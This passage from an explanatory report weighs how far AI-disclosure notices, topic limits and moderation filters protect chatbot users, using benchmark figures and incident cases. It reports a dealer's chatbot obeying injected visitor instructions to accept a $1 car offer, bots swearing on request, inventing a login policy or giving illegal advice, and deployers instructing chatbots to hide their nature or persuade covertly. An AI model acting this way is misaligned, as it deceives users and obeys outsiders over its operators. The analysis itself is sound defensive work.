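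When the researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models, the share of clear answers ranged from 8 per cent for the worst model to 92 per cent for the best. With the best model, about 29 people in 100 would both ask and get a clear answer (0.31 × 0.92). When the researchers added one instruction to suppress disclosure, as a deployer could, even the best models disclosed less than 30 per cent of the time, which would reduce the 29 people to fewer than 10. Some of those who ask indirectly would still work out that they were talking to AI, but a deployer can evidently undo this safeguard with one instruction.

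Users who know they are talking to AI can also ask for a human, if one is available. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of chatbots and mental health, warns that chatbots can give a false impression of human help and delay referral to a person when someone's depression gets worse. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, another review, recommends that such chatbots state their limits, help users find human contacts and make helpline numbers easy to find. A notice above the chat window does not give users a way to reach a person unless the deployer has set one up.

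Suppose that in one month 100 of the clinic's patients would rather speak to a person. If 60 of them see the notice and ask for one, and the phone line answers two-thirds of calls, 40 get through. None get through at two in the morning, when nobody answers the phone. The claim that a notice helps patients reach a person is one of the easier claims about notices to support with evidence, because the clinic can count how many patients ask and how many get through.

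### Whether people check the advice

In trials of human review, radiologists, physicians and caseworkers knew that the advice they received came from a machine, and many still followed it when it was wrong. Telling a patient that a chatbot wrote the advice about her tablets should, in theory, lead her to check it with a pharmacist, but it is unlikely to protect her if she knows less medicine than those reviewers.

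Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling a message as AI-generated did not significantly change how accurate readers judged it to be. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people who learned that advice came from AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice or pass it on.

One reason may be that users can't tell from the word "AI" how often the advice is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews older work in which people trusted computers too little in some settings and too much in others. People relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate, or that they had seen perform better themselves. The paper adds that nobody knows how people adjust their trust over repeated, natural conversations. If the older results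 also apply to AI assistants, "This assistant gets about one medication question in 50 wrong" would probably affect patients more than "This is an AI assistant".

A chatbot's humanlike manner may also affect factual trust less than one would expect. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found in an experiment that users rated a chatbot with a more human design as more humanlike, but not as significantly more intelligent or competent. Telling users that a chatbot is an AI may therefore not make it seem less competent. By contrast, *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) recommends making a system's "bot-ness" explicit because a humanlike manner can encourage misplaced trust. Its participants often treated the chatbot as a human partner.

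Even a notice that lowers trust may lower it for good and bad advice alike. Suppose the clinic's chatbot sends one reply to each of 1,000 patients, 20 of the replies are dangerous, and the notice leads one patient in ten to ignore the reply. Two patients avoid dangerous advice, but 98 ignore sound advice, which might have included telling one of them to go to hospital. If the same 100 patients phone a pharmacist instead, the two can still avoid the dangerous advice, and the other 98 lose a few minutes. A clinic would therefore do better to write "Call our pharmacist on this number before you stop or change a medicine" than to hope that patients infer this from the word "AI". None of these experiments tested such wording.

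### Whether people resist persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a chatbot argue for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign and measured the change in each person's support on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label and a permanent on-screen banner. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those shown the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, so the lack of a reduction can't be explained by people overlooking it.

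Users already knowing they were talking to AI may not fully explain why the disclosure failed, because in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues the label told many readers something new and still made no measurable difference. Messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average, and the AI-labelled and unlabelled versions differed by 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). These were single written messages about four little-known policies, and the word "expert" in the label may have lent the AI some authority that a clinic's notice wouldn't. Earlier results are mixed. The 2024 survey includes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical ones with a human label.

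Ratings of how persuasive a chatbot seems don't measure how much it changes people's minds. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to participants' bodily signals, and the researchers revealed this halfway through. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no matching drop in how much their attitudes shifted. Because the reveal always came at the midpoint, tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings. If a developer cites a survey in which users say they are more wary of a labelled chatbot, a reviewer will probably ask what those users then did.

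AI may persuade mainly through the amount of information it supplies, which would explain why an identity label has so little effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A label doesn't shorten the replies, so a deployer worried about undue influence might reduce it more by limiting their length, though the short replies still persuaded people.

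Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do had a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support then rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. Participants argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable. The researchers caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and they couldn't separate the effect of revealing the chatbot's aim from the effect of revealing that it had been told to hide it. Such a notice would presumably also make a health service's chatbot less persuasive when it encourages vaccination.

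Other warnings about intent have had less effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 eBook readers chose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly designated as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to push them. Warning people beforehand and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced the chatbot's figure to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The two results may differ because people have learned to ignore the word "Sponsored", whereas few have read an order to conceal something from them. People may also mind being pushed towards a book less than towards a political opinion.

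An intent notice also depends on the deployer's honesty, and a deployer that wants to manipulate people won't publish its instructions. The developer of a hosted model doesn't see the notices on a deployer's website, but it receives the standing instruction with each request. It can search these instructions for orders to persuade users covertly, and ask any deployers that give them what their users know.

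### Companions and repeated reminders

Researchers disagree about how much harm companion chatbots do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to the chatbot Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the study as having 183 participants and finding no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students, in which only those who texted another student became less lonely, and a supportive chatbot did no more than a one-sentence diary. The most worrying result comes from a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier, as Osmonbekov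 (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

These experiments compared chatbots with other activities and didn't test notices telling users they are talking to AI. But the participants presumably knew they were talking to a machine, so any harm occurred despite that knowledge.

New York and California now require chatbots to give users regular reminders that they aren't human. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue in an opinion paper that such rules may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasons:

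- People in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and become attached anyway.
- Many confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder might strengthen the bond it should loosen.
- Some users take comfort from the chatbot and feel sad that it isn't a person. Reminding an isolated user of this could make her feel more alone.
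- In the most extreme cases a reminder might contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

Interviews support the first two points. One companion user in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) felt "more safe sharing certain things with AI" because people would judge them for oversharing, and *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who attached emotional significance to conversations with AI while knowing they were artificial. The last point is based on a single death, and the university doesn't claim in its summary that a reminder contributed to it.

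Reminders might help users who lose track of the fact that they are talking to AI. *RealityTest* classes companion use as a setting where people know this at first but may become less sure over time, though only 7 of its 356 reports involved companion use. The review of chatbots and mental health adds that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot can't provide care in a crisis. In the Replika trial, participants who most wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A reminder that made the chatbot seem less human might shrink those effects, but the trial didn't manipulate how human the chatbot seemed, and the effects weren't necessarily harmful.

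Laestadius and Campos-Castillo seem to have the better argument about a lonely user who knows she is talking to an AI. Reminders make more sense for someone confused or delusional, but reminders on a timer go to both kinds of user. Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned users of AI companions to repeated reminders. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr displayed a banner throughout a short chat about policy, which is very different from months of daily conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders, when to pause them and, according to Michigan State University (2026), how best to phrase them.

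The timing of a reminder that the user is talking to AI matters. If a sixteen-year-old tells her homework app that she has thought of hurting herself, an automatic "Remember, I'm only an AI" might come across as a refusal to listen. A helpline number and an adult who can take over would give her somewhere else to turn, even if she already knows the chatbot is an AI.

### People whose cases AI helped decide

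A rejected tenant hasn't talked to the model, so a notice that AI was used in the decision can't protect her from misplaced trust in it. The notice can help her only if she challenges the decision. Unlike most people in a chat window, she may not have known that AI was involved until she got the notice.

Knowing that AI was used may still not give the tenant enough information to act on. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues distinguish a machine's disclosure that it isn't human from an explanation of its decisions that the people affected can understand. "We used AI to help assess your application" is closer to disclosure. The tenant can't learn from it that the model misread her payslip, and she can't tell from her own case whether the ranking is biased. But if many rejected tenants know that a model ranked them, a tenants' group could collect their cases and look for a pattern.

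Suppose a letting agency's ranking wrongly rejects 100 tenants a year, and all of them receive the notice. If 20 ask for a person to review the decision, and that person corrects half of the mistakes, 10 of the 100 rejections are corrected. If the letter gave no contact, none would be. Some of the ten corrections will come after someone else has moved in. The agency could prevent some of this harm by telling people when they apply, while they can still correct a record or ask for a human assessment. None of the experiments above tested decision notices, so a developer would need the agency's own figures on challenges and corrections.

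### What a safety argument can count

Deception about identity is the harm that disclosure can most easily be shown to reduce. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling AI-written text as such cut the share of readers who didn't recognise it from 69 per cent to about 5 per cent. In a chat window where 98 of every 100 users already know they are talking to an AI, the same notice can inform at most two. The reduction also applies only to honest deployers, because a fraudster impersonating someone's bank won't display the notice.

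Telling users they are talking to AI can help them reach a human or get a wrong decision corrected, but most of that benefit comes from the phone line or the second review of the decision. A safety argument should therefore include only the combined benefit of the notice and these measures, at the rate the deployer's records show, and no benefit where the deployer provides only the notice.

A developer should not claim that telling users they are talking to AI reduces manipulation. A developer might claim up to half the effect for a notice that reveals the chatbot's instructions, but only in political conversations like those in the trial, not in shopping. Neither an opening notice nor a reminder has been shown to reduce emotional dependence, and an argument that relies on reminders should list them as a possible source of harm to isolated users.

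None of this is a reason to drop notices. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that hiding a machine's nature without people's agreement would violate their autonomy and dignity. A developer can require disclosure for that reason without claiming that it makes anyone safer. But the developer should be wary of a clinic that treats the notice as a warning to patients and points to it after an accident, because the notice then serves only to assign blame.

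For now, the clinic's notice gets no credit for reducing over-trust in advice. With untested nurses, 80 of the model's 100 dangerous answers reached patients, and all 80 still reach them when the notice is displayed. To justify some credit, the clinic could show the line about calling the pharmacist to a random half of its patients and compare how many in each half call. If the line leads 10 more patients in every 100 to call, and the pharmacist corrects nine in ten dangerous answers, the number left uncorrected would fall from 80 to about 73. This assumes that patients given dangerous advice are as likely to call as other patients.

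## Judging content moderation and limits on subject matter

Unlike a notice, moderation and limits on subject matter can prevent a bad reply or keep it from reaching the patient. A clinic can build them in six ways, and each relies on a model for something different.

| Safeguard | What software outside the chatbot does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions confining the chatbot to a subject | Adds the text to every request | The chatbot ignores the instructions |
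| Retrieval from approved documents | Chooses which documents the chatbot receives | The chatbot adds something that isn't in them |
| Filter on messages or replies | Blocks whatever the filter flags | The filter, usually a model itself, doesn't recognise the harm |
| Hard-coded rule for prices or refunds | Looks up the price, or refuses a payment above a limit | The chatbot promises something else |
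| Age check | Keeps out anyone who fails it | The user lies, or the software guesses wrongly |
| Hand-over to a person | Passes on the conversation and alerts staff | Nothing detects that a person is needed, or nobody answers |

A rule written into code applies whatever is said in the conversation. If a shop's software refuses any refund above £50, a customer who persuades the chatbot to promise £500 still can't get more than £50 from the software, though she may hold the shop to the promise. A tester can check the limit in minutes, and it should hold until somebody changes the code.

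A model will usually follow an instruction such as "discuss only appointments and opening hours", but a safety argument needs an estimate of how often, and that rate can change with each new version. Retrieval doesn't fully control the model's answers either, because the model can ignore the clinic's leaflets and answer from its training. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), from Singapore's government technology agency, cites research in which adding retrieval made models less safe.

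The developer of a hosted model receives the deployer's instructions to the model but can't see a filter or a refund limit that runs on the deployer's own computers. The instructions are therefore the easiest safeguard for the developer to confirm, even though the model can fail to follow them.

### How well chatbots keep to their subject

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave 20 open-weight models written instructions for 21 narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, then asked them factual questions on unrelated subjects such as mathematics. They also had another model rewrite each question to look relevant to the job. The table shows results in English for four of the models.

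| Model | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones | Answered questions within its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 36% | 99% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 29% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 70% | 4% | 100% |
| Mistral (24B) | 100% | 76% | 73% |

Mistral was best at keeping to its subject, but it also turned away about a quarter of the people it was meant to help. Lei and colleagues report that on average the models failed to refuse 12.24 per cent of plain off-topic questions and 70.72 per cent of disguised ones. The 12.24 per cent figure doesn't fit their own English results, where the average for all 20 models would exceed 18 per cent even if the eight missing from the main table had refused every plain off-topic question.

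They treat any off-topic answer as a sign that the deployer has lost control of the chatbot. This seems too strong, since a model that helps with algebra may still refuse to discuss overdoses. But the results matter for the clinic that has no nurse and limits the chatbot's subject matter instead of reviewing its answers. Suppose its chatbot runs on gpt-oss-120b and would otherwise give 100 dangerous answers about medicines. If it refuses those questions as often as it refuses plainly off-topic ones, about 20 answers would reach patients, compared with 80 if untested nurses reviewed them. However, "Should I take my blood pressure tablet before Thursday's appointment?" sounds like clinic business, so the refusal rate for disguised off-topic questions may be the better guide. At that rate, about 64 answers would reach patients.

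The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Prompts that reminded the models of their instructions raised Llama-3.3's overall score by 41 per cent, but a deployer that uses them still depends on the model to follow those instructions. The clinic could avoid the problem by replacing the text box with buttons for booking, cancelling and opening hours, each with a fixed reply. Patients could not ask about anything else, which is the purpose of the clinic's limit.

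### What moderation tools catch

A filter can let harmful text through (a *false negative*) or flag harmless text (a *false positive*). A safety argument needs both rates, because deployers tend to loosen or remove a filter that keeps interrupting ordinary users.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models judge a piece of text against a policy the deployer writes, and return a verdict with their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), deployers then decide whether and how to use the verdict.

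The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives neither error rate. It reports that, when judging a text against several policies at once, the larger model was right 46.3 per cent of the time and the smaller 43.6 per cent. OpenAI counted a model as right only if it judged every policy correctly, so these figures understate accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 93 per cent of the time, independently, would score about 48 per cent.

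On an older set of moderation examples, both models scored 82.9 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful text caught with the share of flags that were correct. A filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful text and is right in 73.5 per cent of its flags would get that score. A filter that catches 73.5 per cent and is right in 95 per cent of its flags would get the same score, but it would miss more than five times as much harmful text. The maker of a homework app therefore can't tell from the score which kind of filter it has.

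In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells filters, measured both error rates for many of the available tools. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 89.0 per cent of harmful requests, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4 per cent, and Google's small ShieldGemma model caught 18.3 per cent. An argument that relies only on deployers using "a moderation tool" could depend on any of these.

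Results also depend on the language and the kind of harm. In Meta's own tests, reported in *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the filter caught 69 per cent of harmful replies in English but only 43 per cent on average in seven other languages, including Spanish and Hindi. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* leaves it to deployers to make sure that the tool is safe in languages other than English. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients probably doesn't know that it would have to test the filter in Spanish itself.

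Most filters look for general categories such as violence or hate, but many deployers need a filter for their own rules. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner doesn't want it to discuss self-harm at all. A general filter may pass a kind and sensible reply on the subject, even though the reply breaks the owner's rule. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested filters on user-written policies. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest catch rate in Waibl and colleagues' test of requests, at 94.9 per cent, but in the *AdaGuard* tests it caught 26.2 per cent of the breaches in one set and 2.25 per cent in another. GPT-5.2 caught 93.8 and 74.9 per cent, though about three in ten of its flags in the first set were wrong.

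Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpGuard* that general filters also miss harmful questions phrased in the jargon of finance, medicine or law. In a test they designed, their specialist filter beat a leading general one by up to 8.9 per cent on questions and 15.3 per cent on replies. Even a specialist filter is unlikely to detect that a polite reply gives the wrong dose for a particular patient. Llama Guard 4 has a category for specialised medical advice, whether right or wrong, so a clinic could use it to decide which replies to hold for the nurse. However, she would never see the replies that the filter missed.

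OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers deployers six policies, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI calls them a starting point to combine with other safeguards, and gives no error rates. The maker of the homework app could use them instead of defining these harms itself. But none of the six has suicide or self-harm in its title, so they may not flag the message from the sixteen-year-old who writes that she has been thinking of hurting herself.

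Suppose the maker adds a policy for self-harm and sends flagged conversations to an adult. Waibl and colleagues found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 86.5 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm. If 100 students write such messages and the adult answers two-thirds of the alerts, about 58 students would get a response from the adult. The number could be lower, because a student in distress may hint at self-harm rather than ask for anything harmful.

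### A filter on 100,000 conversations

Suppose a deployer's chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month, 100 of them harmful, and the filter makes one decision about each conversation. The table applies published error rates to these conversations. Its first three rows use Waibl and colleagues' results for requests, and the last uses Meta's own results for replies.

| Filter | Harmful text caught | Harmless text flagged | Missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 |
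|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0%, but could be up to 1.3% | 11 | 0 to 1,300 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 26 | 2,300 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 30 | 2,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 69% | 11% | 31 | 11,000 |

In the third row, the filter flags about 2,070 conversations a month, and only 70 of them are harmful. Reviewing every flagged conversation for two minutes takes staff 69 hours. With nearly 30 false alarms for every real case, reviewers may well start closing alerts unread. If the filter instead blocks everything it flags, about 2,000 people with harmless questions get a refusal.

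The gap between the two Llama Guard rows comes mostly from differences in the tests. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, which real users often produce, and used only 300 harmless examples. A filter that raised no false alarms on 300 examples might still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.3 per cent. When they tested Llama Guard 4 on replies, as Meta did, it flagged 2.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

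Safety filters can raise far more false alarms in ordinary conversation than a benchmark suggests. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports on detectors that look for danger building up over a long conversation. One of them, with its threshold set on a benchmark, flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample. Another still flagged between 11.6 and 20 per cent of ordinary chats after recalibration. Filters that check each message separately are also more likely to flag a harmless conversation the longer it runs. A false alarm rate of 2 per cent per message would flag about 18 per cent of harmless ten-message conversations if the errors were independent.

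A deployer can count false alarms by reading what the filter flagged, but it has no list of what the filter missed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without relying on the software's verdicts. If such a sample contains no missed crises, the true rate of missed crises is probably below about 3 in 600, or 0.5 per cent of all conversations. This limit is useful where crises are common. But if only 100 of the deployer's 100,000 conversations are harmful, a limit of 0.5 per cent allows for 500 misses, so a filter that catches nothing could produce the same result. The deployer would learn more by testing the filter on messages it knows to be harmful.

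### When two layers miss the same things

A developer may want to count both its model's refusals and the deployer's filter. Suppose the model answers 20 of every 100 harmful requests, and the filter, tested separately, misses 30 per cent of harmful answers. Multiplying the two rates gives 6 harmful answers reaching users per 100 requests (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

That calculation assumes that the filter works as well on the 20 requests that got past the model as on the 80 that didn't. If the same requests are hard for the filter, it might catch only 5 of the 20, so 15 would get through. It could still catch 70 per cent overall by catching 65 of the 80 requests that the model would have refused anyway.

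Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If one layer fails at rate *p*₁ and the other at rate *p*₂ on the same requests, both fail at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, and it is zero when one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. With failure rates of 0.2 and 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.152, or about 15 harmful answers in 100. The correlation can't exceed about 0.76 here, where all 20 harmful answers get through the filter and it adds no protection.

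A filter from the model's own developer is likely to share some of the model's blind spots. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its gpt-oss models, so a deployer that uses it to check a gpt-oss chatbot is relying on two models with a common origin. If their training data rarely mentioned a dangerous online challenge by its newest nickname, the chatbot might explain the challenge and the filter might let the explanation through. Meta built Llama Guard 4 from its Llama 4 Scout model and warns that the filter's training data may limit its judgement.

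With a hosted model, the deployer's filter may repeat a check that the developer already runs. OpenAI says it screens content on subjects such as biology and self-harm with models like those behind its Moderation API, the filtering service it offers to deployers. A deployer that adds this service to an OpenAI model may therefore gain much less protection than the filter's published catch rate suggests.

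Choosing another supplier's filter probably helps, but it doesn't make the layers independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which models from different companies gave the same answer in most cases where both were wrong. Some requests are hard for any model to judge.

A second filter can also add little because it rarely acts. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) gave a Claude model and a Gemini model the same instructions for moderating answers to biology questions. Gemini allowed 508 of 1,664 answers on which Claude warned, redacted or refused. It refused 21 answers, and Claude also refused 13 of them, so adding Gemini as a second check would have changed at most eight outcomes. The counts don't show which model's judgement was better.

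Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around two older open-weight models against an attacker who knew the defences. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more harmful requests got through the whole stack than would have if the safeguards failed independently. They found that much of this overlap in failures came from some requests being harder to block than others, whatever the type of safeguard. The overlap may be smaller for the clinic's ordinary patients than for a determined attacker, but nobody seems to have measured it for them.

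*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much can depend on the assumption that safety techniques fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they all failed on the same cases.

Before claiming that a filter reduces risk, the developer can collect several hundred harmful requests that its model answered, run the filter on those answers, and count how many it catches. If the filter catches 25 per cent, the safety argument should use that figure, even if the supplier's published rate is 70 per cent. The developer would have to repeat the test for each filter its deployers use and each new version of the model.

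A rule in code is less likely to share the model's blind spots, because it doesn't depend on training data. The clinic's software could hold every reply that names a drug on the pharmacy's list, even if the chatbot and the filter misjudge the reply. The list would miss misspellings and phrases like "your water tablets", and it would hold many harmless replies, but the software would still find a drug's name when a model misunderstood the drug.

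## What went wrong when customer chatbots lacked these safeguards

Five companies and one city have made news with chatbots that lacked at least one safeguard against bad answers. The table lists them in the order the failures began.

| Deployer | What the chatbot told people | What was missing | Did the supplier's policy require it then? | Who noticed | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
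| Air Canada, 2022 | Passengers could claim a bereavement discount after flying | A check of the chatbot's answers against the airline's rules | Unknown; no supplier named | A passenger | The passenger for 15 months, then the airline |
| Chevrolet dealer in California, 2023 | A new car for $1 was a "legally binding offer" | Limits on subject matter, and prices fixed in code | No such rule reported | Visitors to the website | The dealer and its software vendor, mostly in embarrassment |
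| New York City, 2023 to 2026 | Employers could take a cut of workers' tips | Tests by people who knew the law | No such rule reported | Journalists | Taxpayers, and perhaps workers and tenants |
| DPD, a parcel firm, 2024 | DPD was the worst delivery firm in the world | A way to reach a person, and a filter for swearing | Unknown; no supplier named | A customer | The customer, who still had no parcel, and DPD's reputation |
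| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, 2025 | Each subscription covered only one device | A notice that AI wrote the reply, and a person to check it | Unknown; no supplier named | Subscribers | Subscribers, and Anysphere through cancellations |
| FoloToy, a toy maker, 2025 | Where to find matches and how to light them | Filters suited to children that held up in long conversations | Yes, in general terms | A consumer group | FoloToy, in lost sales; any harm to children is unknown |

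### What the suppliers' rules required

Only the FoloToy case clearly involved a breach of a supplier's rule. FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI suspended the company after the consumer group published its tests. FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its policies "prohibit any use of our services to exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18". The rule forbids an outcome, so a toy maker still has to work out which filter to install and how to test it.

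The policies Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2026 would probably have changed little in the other cases. Anthropic's policy would have required Cursor's support bot to disclose that it was AI, if a bot that answers emails counts as a chatbot. But neither company requires a person to review answers about refunds, car prices or parcels.

New York's chatbot is a harder case because Anthropic's review rule exempts general information. The question "Can a business take its workers' tips?" could easily be treated as general, but an employer who acts on a wrong answer takes money from workers who never saw the chatbot.

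### Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, doesn't support the common claim that the case is an early example of AI inventing a policy. A security executive makes this claim in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article about Cursor. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers noted that the airline had given no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and someone at the airline may simply have typed the wrong rule into a script.

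Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when the chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page with a rule that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt relied on the reply, flew, applied within the 90 days and was turned down.

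Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers rejected both arguments. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The text may have been scripted, which matters for a safety argument because the fixed replies triggered by a clinic's chatbot buttons can be wrong too. The clinic would still need someone to check each reply against its current rules, and again whenever a rule changed.

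### Rules left to the model's judgement

The Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot from Fullpath, a firm that sells software to car dealers. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT, as a notice in its chat window disclosed. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), a software engineer named Chris White saw the notice while looking at cars, and it prompted him to test the chatbot's limits. He asked it to write some computer code, and it did.

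Other visitors soon went further. Chris Bakke told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply with a phrase about a legally binding offer, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The chatbot then accepted his offer of $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. Business Insider noted that the deal wasn't binding. Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and got the chatbot to cut the price of a used car from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a weekend at a resort, according to The Decoder. A dealer should probably worry more about a discount like this one, because an honest customer might reasonably believe an offer of 7 per cent off but wouldn't believe an offer of a $1 car.

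In both conversations the chatbot followed a visitor's instructions as if the dealer had written them. Software outside the model could have looked up each car's price and blocked any reply containing a different figure, no matter who the visitor claimed to be.

DPD's chatbot had a similar problem with swearing. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was using it to trace a parcel in January 2024. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot told him it was barred from swearing, then swore when he asked it to. This suggests that DPD, or whoever built the chatbot, relied on the model to follow a rule against swearing, even though swear words are easy to block with a fixed list.

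New York City's chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, was supposed to avoid such problems by drawing on official documents. When the city launched it in October 2023, officials promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". But reporters found that it gave illegal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) lists some of its answers, which said that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The reporting doesn't establish whether the software retrieved the wrong pages or the model departed from the right ones.

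The city responded by rewriting the notice on the chatbot's page to warn people not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Apparently nobody had added the warning to the chatbot's instructions. Even if someone had, the employer asking about tips would still have got the wrong answer.

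### Nobody to take over the conversation

DPD's chatbot became famous for swearing, but Beauchamp's main problem was that he couldn't get help. The chatbot couldn't tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a person or give him the call centre's number, he said in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*. He only started asking it for jokes and poems after that. A phone number under the chat window would have helped him more than a politer chatbot. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot at once, but Beauchamp still hadn't found his parcel when TechInformed covered the story.

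In April 2025 Cursor began logging some customers out when they switched between computers. Those who emailed support got a reply from "Sam", an AI, saying this was expected under a login policy. According to eWeek, one such email called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". No such policy existed. Customers didn't know that Sam was an AI, so they didn't know they needed to ask for a person. Some cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a co-founder, publicly corrected the error.

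A software fault on slow connections caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Each complaint was therefore also a report of the fault, but Sam, the support bot, blamed a policy that didn't exist, which made the matter look settled. A human support agent would probably have known that there was no such policy, or would have asked an engineer.

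Truell said the company would now label any AI-written support email and had refunded the developer who raised the issue. The label keeps customers from being misled into thinking Sam is a person, but it probably wouldn't have made them doubt the invented policy.

Having a person available doesn't always help either. On the day of booking, Moffatt phoned Air Canada, but only to ask an employee how large the discount would be. Moffatt already had an answer about applying later and no reason to doubt it. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against doing so.

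### Faults that simple tests could have found

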